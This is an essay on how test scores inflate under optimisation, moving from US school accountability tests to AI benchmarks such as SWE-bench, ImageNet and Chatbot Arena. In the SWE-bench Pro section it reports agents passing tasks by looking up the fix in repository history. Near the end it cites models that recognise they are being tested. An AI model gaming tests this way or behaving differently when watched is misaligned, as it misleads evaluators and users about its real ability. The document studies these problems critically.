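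In a smaller study, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests in mathematics and science. Across schools, average scores on these three tests correlated with one another at between 0.71 and 0.88. The average TAAS mathematics score correlated with the average on the other mathematics test at 0.02, although the correlation among individual pupils was 0.46. With so few schools, the true school-level figure could be as high as about 0.45, still far below 0.71. In these schools, the TAAS gave some information about which pupils were stronger but almost none about which schools were. Klein and colleagues warn that the 20 schools did not represent Texas, but if the pattern were general, it would be a serious problem for a state that judged schools by the score.

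### Kentucky, Chicago and other states

In Kentucky, the two tests were more closely matched. Education Week (2008) reports that the state's test in the 1990s was designed to measure similar skills to NAEP. Yet from 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose dramatically on the state test while slipping slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the rise "bogus". He had investigated the state's gains with Sheila Barron in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed the early gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

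From 1996–97, Chicago schools and pupils faced new penalties for low scores. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that mathematics and reading scores then rose sharply on the high-stakes test, but younger pupils did not improve on a low-stakes state test. Jacob studied answers to individual questions and traced the gains to greater effort and to skills specific to the high-stakes test. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies.

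*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) collects further comparisons with NAEP, including Ho's comparison of 26 states and Jacob's later comparison of four. The table also includes the Texas reading results. All gains are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
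| New York, eighth-grade mathematics, 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Four states, mathematics, 1992–2003 | 0.09 a year | 0.05 a year |
| Four states, reading, 1992–2003 | 0.06 a year | 0.02 a year |

State-test scores rose faster than NAEP scores in every row, but by very different amounts. In the four states, the NAEP gain in mathematics was more than half the state-test gain, whereas in New York it was less than a fifth. The state tests therefore exaggerated progress far more in New York than in the four states, where much of the gain was real.

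### Other reasons for the tests to disagree

A fixed difference between two tests cannot explain why scores rise faster on one than on the other. If NAEP were simply harder, scores on it would be lower every year but could still rise at the same rate. Ho and Polikoff point out that any explanation must involve something that changed more on one test than on the other.

Curriculum is one possible explanation. Schools may have taught more of what the state test covered, and NAEP may have given that material less weight. Whether this counts as inflation depends on what people take the score to mean. The TAAS gains could be accurate if Texans only wanted their children to master the skills on the state's list, but if they wanted children who could read and do mathematics, the gains needed to appear on NAEP too. Klein and colleagues ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from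 the rest of the country, which seems a fair question. Kentucky tried to match NAEP, so a curriculum mismatch is harder to blame there.

A stronger objection is that pupils have little reason to try hard on NAEP. Klein and colleagues reply that any lack of effort should be about the same each year, so it would lower NAEP scores without affecting the gains. But this reply leaves out effort on the TAAS. If pupils began to try harder on the TAAS as its stakes rose, its scores would have risen faster than NAEP scores without coaching or any change in learning. Jacob's Chicago results suggest that this does happen. The new scores might then measure ability better than the old ones, but the rise would still not be evidence of better teaching.

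The pupils who take each test can also change, so an audit test needs checking too. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities over this period, which would have inflated even the modest NAEP gains. Kentucky had a similar dispute over its NAEP reading gains. One researcher estimated how the missing pupils would have scored, but a critic quoted in Education Week (1999) dismissed the exercise as comparing "apples to oranges".

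A critic in Nonpartisan Education Review blames most score inflation on cheating and lax security, not stakes or coaching, and objects that the tests in an early study by Koretz carried no stakes. If this is right, securing the test papers might help more than lowering the stakes. The already inflated scores would still overstate learning, because marks gained by cheating are no more evidence of learning than marks gained by coaching.

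Small differences between trends mean little because they have so many possible causes. CRESST (2003), a report from an American centre for research on testing, concludes that the simple comparison of trends is useful only when the difference is very large. The differences in the New York and Texas reading results are probably large enough. For smaller differences, the report suggests finding out which skills have improved and comparing them with the skills people think the score represents.

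A held-out measure also cannot show why the goal improved. In *Improving Student Achievement*, Grissmer, Flanagan and colleagues used NAEP scores from many states and concluded that mathematics had improved significantly in most of them, probably because of education reforms. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents this as a direct conflict with Klein and colleagues, whose paper came from the same research organisation in the same year. The two papers do disagree about whether Texas's NAEP gains were unusual, but pressure on schools could produce both some real learning and a much larger rise in scores, as fourth-grade mathematics in Texas suggests.

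### Designing a check that lasts

Even a test that samples a subject fairly can become a poor sample if its questions are predictable. Ho and Polikoff describe how teachers notice which topics and question formats recur and give them more and more weight. But test designers repeat questions to keep scores comparable from year to year. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, considers this a conflict between measuring pupils and judging their teachers, and proposes a separate test for each purpose. One stays stable, carries no stakes for schools and tracks progress over time. The other determines rewards and changes so much each year that teachers can prepare for it only by teaching the subject.

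Koretz and Beguin suggested a cheaper check, which is to hide *audit items* in the ordinary test. Some would cover neglected parts of the subject, and others would ask about familiar material in an unfamiliar way. If pupils improved on the ordinary questions but not on the audit items, the gain would probably be inflation. Koretz and colleagues later found the idea promising in theory, but a real test has little room for extra questions, and topics are often neglected because they are expensive to test.

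A few hundred randomly chosen pupils a year would be enough for the district's own check, as long as nobody uses their results to rank or reward schools. AI developers can apply the same principle to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that the company's automated graders do not have access to the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning.

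### How repeated use wears out a check

People can also bring a held-out measure into the optimisation by using its results to make decisions. Suppose the district tries 20 lesson plans that are all equally good and checks each on 400 pupils, about half of whom pass. Chance alone will make the top-scoring plan's pass rate look nearly 5 percentage points too high.

The damage can be far greater when people use each result to decide what to try next. For example, suppose someone knows none of the answers to a check test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, but may submit answer sheets and see their total scores. If they fill in 1,000 sheets by tossing a coin, the best will score about 55%. If they then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, and make a final sheet from the most common answer to each question, it will score about 79%. The same sheet would score only about 50% on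 a fresh test, because it contains no knowledge of the subject. Blum and Hardt described this kind of attack in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about rankings in machine learning competitions.

In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed a way to answer many such queries safely. The analyst has free access to the training set but can reach the held-out set only through a program. When the analyst asks how well a model performs, the program calculates the answer on both sets. If the answers are close, it returns the one from the training set, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with a little random noise and deducts one unit from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data.

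The number of safe queries therefore depends mostly on how often the analyst overfits. For a given accuracy, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that reveal a discrepancy can grow only with roughly the square of its size. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data where no model could exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who used an ordinary held-out set to choose variables appeared to reach more than 60%, while the reusable version showed about 50%.

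A district can get some of this protection by reporting less. If the yes-or-no test gave scores only to the nearest 10%, nearly all the coin-toss sheets would score 50%, and their author could hardly tell which ones had done better. An audit that reports only whether a gain carried over will stay useful longer than one that publishes a detailed score for every plan.

### A new test set for ImageNet

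Optimisation can degrade a measure much less than these examples suggest. For years, researchers compared image-recognition models on the same 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection and kept the methods that scored well. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to collect new photographs and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

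Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, although the drop resembles the inflation in school tests. The models stayed in largely the same order, and each extra point on the old photographs went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been adapting their models to the old photographs, the later models' advantage should have shrunk on the new set.

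In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of an 11.7-point drop to how the replication chose its photographs. To match the difficulty of the old set, it had selected them by how many people agreed with the label. Each photograph had a limited number of judges, so some passed by luck and were harder to recognise than their ratings implied. This is the optimizer's curse, here affecting how the check was built. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred machine learning competitions and found little evidence that reusing test sets had done substantial harm.

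These results are good evidence that a held-out set can still rank models correctly after years of ordinary competition. But they come from an earlier generation of models, and they do not address models trained on the test answers. The test set's size also helped. With 50,000 photographs, the top score among 1,000 equally good models would overstate that model's accuracy by only about 0.6 points. In the district's audit, the top score among 20 lesson plans overstates that plan's performance by nearly 5 points, so the audit can be used for far fewer comparisons before it needs new questions and new pupils.

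## Judging a public AI benchmark that developers already optimise

Years of competition on the ImageNet photographs did little harm to the ranking of models, but developers of current AI systems have more ways to raise a score, and most readers see only the number a developer reports. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that consists of 500 repairs to real software. Suppose a reader learns in February 2026 that a new model has solved 80.9% of them, the best result at the time, and wants to know how well the model would repair other software.

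### Five hundred small repairs

Each task began as a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own. The evaluators then run the tests that failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, along with tests that passed both times, to check that the new code hasn't broken anything else. The system never sees the tests and has to pass them all.

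The original SWE-bench of 2023 contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them. Three people labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of the three saw a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one, so the change of tasks alone doubled the same model's score.

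Most of the repairs are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 need changes to only one or two lines. The tests also don't check whether the new code is secure or easy to maintain. Even a perfect score would therefore be evidence about small repairs to 12 well-known projects.

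### How OpenAI chose the problems it audited

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the tasks. The audit covered the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

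The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that 59.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed. That figure applies only to the 138 problems that were audited, 82 of which were flawed, so the audit shows that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. The true share may be higher, since nobody audited the other 362, but we cannot apply the 59.4% to them. The audited problems were ones a strong model kept failing, and these are much more likely to be broken than problems it solves every time.

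Looking only at failures also misses tests so weak that a wrong fix passes. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two studies of SWE-bench that found many apparent successes came from weak tests or leaked solutions. Excluding those cases cut the success rates by more than half.

Tests that reject correct fixes lower honest scores, so they can also make a very high score suspect. If no honest attempt can pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. By September 2026, developers were reporting higher scores. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells access to coding models, lists 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that result covers all 500 problems, the model passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. It may have seen the answers, or it may have guessed some of the required names. Some of the flawed problems may also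 be solvable, since OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible".

### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail the task did not provide, that this parameter was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the field had gained in six months.

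OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the correct fix, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced some of the fixes or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number, which is hard to explain unless the task was in its training data.

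A model's ability to recite a fix is good evidence of leakage but a poor guide to its extent. The model may not know the fix for the next problem, and it might have solved both problems without having seen the answers. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but doesn't estimate how many points this adds to their scores. The flawed tests make leakage matter more, because a model that remembers an arbitrary function name can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

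### SWE-bench Pro and its 57-point rise

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Its 731 public tasks require longer fixes, averaging 107 lines across four files. To discourage developers from training on these tasks, Deng and colleagues took the code from projects whose licences restrict commercial reuse. They also bought code from start-ups for 276 private tasks and held back another 858 tasks to test for overfitting later.

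According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise came from a change in test conditions. Deng and colleagues reported the 23.3% for GPT-5, in runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes later runs with up to 250 steps and no cost limit. In those runs, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 41.8%, up from 25.9% in the limited runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, up from 17.6%, though neither model had changed.

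OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

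These figures agree better than they seem to. OpenAI's count includes solvable tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this category, and the agents put 4.1% there. Subtracting these tasks leaves 24.7% and 23.3%, both close to the outsider's upper figure. If about a quarter of the tasks have no fair solution, a score of 80.3% is again higher than a model could fairly earn.

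In March 2026, it came to light that AI agents could also pass SWE-bench Pro tasks by looking up the fix, because the test environment contained each project's full history. Morph cites a user who found an agent doing this in 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers of the agent's software closed the loophole that month. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark over such copying. On 22 September 2026, Scale released a second version with 642 validated public tasks.

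### Four causes of a rising score

Discussions of these benchmarks often blame everything on Goodhart's law, but only some of the causes are Goodhart effects.

*Faulty items* are not caused by optimisation. The bad tests in SWE-bench Verified were there in August 2024, before anyone had tuned a model to the benchmark. But they matter more as scores rise. Once models solve nearly all the fair problems, most of the remaining points come from unfair ones, and in that range the score is a poor measure of skill. This resembles the extremal failure of a school test that is too easy for its best pupils.

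*Leakage* can happen without anyone aiming at the score, because developers train on huge amounts of public code that happens to include the answers. The score is then misleading, but not because of pressure on the benchmark. Leakage is a Goodhart effect in the full sense if developers train on the tasks to look better. An agent's habit of looking up the fix is also a Goodhart effect if training rewarded it for passing tests by any available means.

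Selective reporting causes a regressional effect. A developer who tries several versions and publishes only the best result is selecting partly for luck, as a district does when it gives a scholarship to the top scorer.

*Real progress* is the remaining cause, and the private tasks provide evidence for it. GPT-4o solved 3.6% of the private commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1, released more than a year later, solved 17.8%. Neither could have learned this code from the public internet. On the public SWE-bench Verified, they scored 33.2% and over 70%. The newer model was therefore much better, as its public score indicated, whatever else had affected that score.

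### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote, is the best-documented case of selective reporting. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large developers could test many private versions there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest rating would have been about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 rating points, the excess would be 20 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an equally good model.

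Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models that anyone can download had received 29.7% between them. Developers can train on these data. In one experiment, adding them to the training mix raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The site's operators replied that any developer may submit as many versions as it likes. They pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed list of questions, so gains on it need not carry over to human votes. They also objected that a simulation in the paper treated differences between versions as luck, when some versions really are better.

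This last objection is partly right, since the top-scoring of 27 versions is probably better than the average one as well as luckier. Votes cast after its release gradually remove the effect of luck on its score, but they can't show whether the version is more useful or merely suits the tastes of people who vote on chatbots. Giving every developer the same right to test also doesn't tell readers how many versions each one tried, which they need to know before they can discount the result.

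Developers make a similar choice when they report coding scores, because they pick the *scaffold*, the software a model needs to search files and run commands. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 had scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. A score obtained with an excellent scaffold can be genuine, but a customer who uses a worse one won't get the same results.

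### Comparing scores that should agree

Readers can look for these problems by comparing scores that should be similar. Optimisation could explain each of the gaps below, but so could something else.

| Comparison | First score | Second score | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | Start-ups' code may be harder |
| The same, GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | The same |
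| SWE-bench Verified and fresh problems, same AI system | 43.2% | 19.25% | Only the older tasks had human screening |
| Developer's own run and Scale's run of SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4% | 41.0% | The developer may have a better scaffold |

A model's scores on public and commercial tasks are comparable only if they come from the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4's 9.1% on the commercial tasks probably dates from the early runs with a limited budget, in which it scored 17.6% on the public tasks, a gap of 8.5 points. Morph instead compares the 9.1% with a public score of 42.7%, which gives a gap of about 34 points. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports similarly small early gaps of 5 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 8 for GPT-5.

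If start-ups' code is simply harder, every model should do worse on it, so a much larger drop for one model than for others is more revealing. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 lost 15.7 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 lost 10.0. The 5.7-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about 9 points if we treat the four scores as independent.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports the 24-point gap between old and fresh problems and suggests overfitting as a cause. Overfitting may explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o's score had also doubled, without any overfitting, when OpenAI removed unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Comparing only fresh problems avoids this difficulty. The same AI system solved 22.96% of those from the original 12 projects and 18.89% from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with the projects therefore seems to help, but by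 much less than 24 points.

Fresh problems can also separate models that an old benchmark can't. Morph's list gives Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost identical scores on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9% and 80.8%. On tasks from January 2026, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists 43.8% for Opus 4.5 and 52.9% for Opus 4.6. The published figures suggest this set had only 48 tasks, so the 9-point difference is uncertain.

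None of these comparisons measures how useful a repair is to the people who maintain the software. Measuring that requires asking them whether they would accept the new code.

A reader who saw a score of 80.9% could reasonably conclude that the model makes small repairs to familiar Python projects far better than one that scored 33%. The score would not justify preferring it to a model that scored 80.0%, because chance alone gives each result on 500 problems a margin of error of about 3.5 points. It also would not mean that the model could fix four out of five faults in a company's private code. The company would learn more about that by trying the model on 50 of its own recent faults.

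### Private sets, fresh items, indices and retirement

Evaluators have tried several responses, and each deals with only some of the four causes.

Private tasks are the strongest protection against leakage. But OpenAI and the outsider could audit only SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, so if a quarter of the commercial tasks are also unfair, people outside Scale have no way to find out. The commercial set is also small, which makes its scores less precise. Private tasks don't stay secret for ever either, because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to that company's computers.

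Fresh tasks limit leakage without secrecy, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. They don't prevent faulty tests, which become more likely when evaluators have to produce new tasks every month. Their difficulty also varies, so a higher score than the month before may only reflect easier tasks.

Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces the effect of an inflated score on any one of them. If one of ten equally weighted scores is 15 points too high, the index is 1.5 points too high. That error is tolerable when models are far apart, but it can change the order of close rivals, and the index does not show which score caused it. If the same kind of leakage affects all ten benchmarks, averaging does not help.

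Retiring a benchmark stops people from relying on a bad number, but it also ends a series that allowed comparisons over time. Whoever announces the retirement may also have an interest in it. The Decoder pointed out that declaring a benchmark contaminated could help OpenAI against rivals that scored well on it. The evidence is still worth considering, especially because OpenAI's own models were among the contaminated ones and others agree that the benchmark has problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%.

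Fixing a flawed benchmark is sometimes better than retiring it. Scale's new version has 89 fewer public tasks than the old one, in which OpenAI had counted 200 to 249 broken tasks, so Scale has presumably either fixed many of the others or disagreed with OpenAI about them. Independent runs also help counter selective reporting. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) notes that the maintainers of SWE-bench tested the current models themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes running similar tests, with the same set-up for every model.

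### Are flawed evaluations still evidence?

Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. Even a bad evaluation gives some information to people who understand what it measured, and policymakers who reject it often have nothing better. He asks for a full account of what the evaluators did, enough context to interpret the result, and a decision that the result could change. He also thinks some uses of evaluations unavoidably conflict. Developers can't demonstrate a model's ability with the tests they used to build it, and an audit that keeps its questions secret is less open to the public.

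In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser and colleagues accept that measurement is useful. But they argue that building a better test, the usual response when one fails, is necessary but not enough, because the same competition will degrade the new test too. They want institutions to study why each test failed and check regularly whether the new one still tracks what it was meant to. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top models with similar scores, and gains that don't appear in the real world. They also propose *sunset clauses*, under which a benchmark becomes invalid unless someone revalidates it, and oppose single combined scores because these hide trade-offs.

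The history of SWE-bench supports much of this. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Verified for 18 months, but its replacement for only about five. Both benchmarks took their tests from the records of software projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular fix. The replacement had the same faults because its tests came from the same kind of source. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluation, which is the kind of lesson Gasser and colleagues hope for.

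But the same history weakens Gasser and colleagues' claim that tests decay because of optimisation. Many of the faults were there from the beginning, so a careful audit before publication would have helped more than a theory of competition. They also describe benchmarks as direct inputs to what a model learns to maximise. That is true only if developers train on the benchmark or on something similar. Many benchmarks affect a model less directly, when developers use the scores to choose between versions.

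Manheim's position is the better guide for someone who must use a score to make a decision today, while the remedies Gasser and colleagues propose are more useful to whoever runs the benchmark. With a sunset clause, somebody would have had to re-examine SWE-bench Verified while its scores still distinguished between the best models. If the benchmark had passed, people could have kept using it as imperfect evidence, as Manheim wants.

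### Public scores for honesty

*Design Sketches for Collective Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes using public benchmarks to make AI systems more honest, according to Longterm Wiki's summary in *Epistemic Virtue Evals*. Regular rankings would compare how well systems judge their own certainty, how clearly they commit themselves, and whether they flatter users or favour their makers. The reasoning is that in AI "you get what you can measure", so companies would compete on honesty if buyers could see the results. The organisers would occasionally change their methods to discourage companies from training for the test.

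Some of these qualities are easier to score safely than others. A model is *well calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the statements it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. Calibration alone is easy to fake. A model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, and completely useless. The proposal would use measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true answer counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If the real chance is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

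p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

A benchmark can grade a model's stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches the true one, so a model gains nothing by misstating its confidence. A model that always says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25, while one that says 90% and is right nine times out of ten averages 0.09. If the questions are about events that haven't happened yet, the answers also can't leak into training. But a model that forecasts elections well may still be overconfident about medicine.

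Flattery is harder to score. The proposed test asks a factual question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and measures how much the answer changes. A model that gives the same false answer both times gets a perfect score, so the test needs a separate check for accuracy. Developers who know the format can also train a model to ignore an opinion in the opening sentence, and that model may still flatter people in long conversations.

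Benchmark scores can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Gasser and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can do this, and compare it with the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. This is less of a problem for coding scores, because a correct software repair is still correct if the model knew it was being tested, and it shows at least that the model can do the repair. But if a model is honest only because it has recognised a test, users can learn almost nothing from its score about the answers they will get.

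Changing the methods would help only if developers could not easily prepare for the changes. The wiki's version of the plan announces them in advance out of fairness, which also gives developers time to train for them. The organisers could instead keep only the questions secret, as schools do with exams. They would also need a check outside the test. For example, reviewers could compare the model's claims with the facts in a sample of ordinary conversations, used with the users' permission. Separate results for each quality would be safer than a single title of "most honest AI", which a company could win by improving whichever quality was easiest to train.
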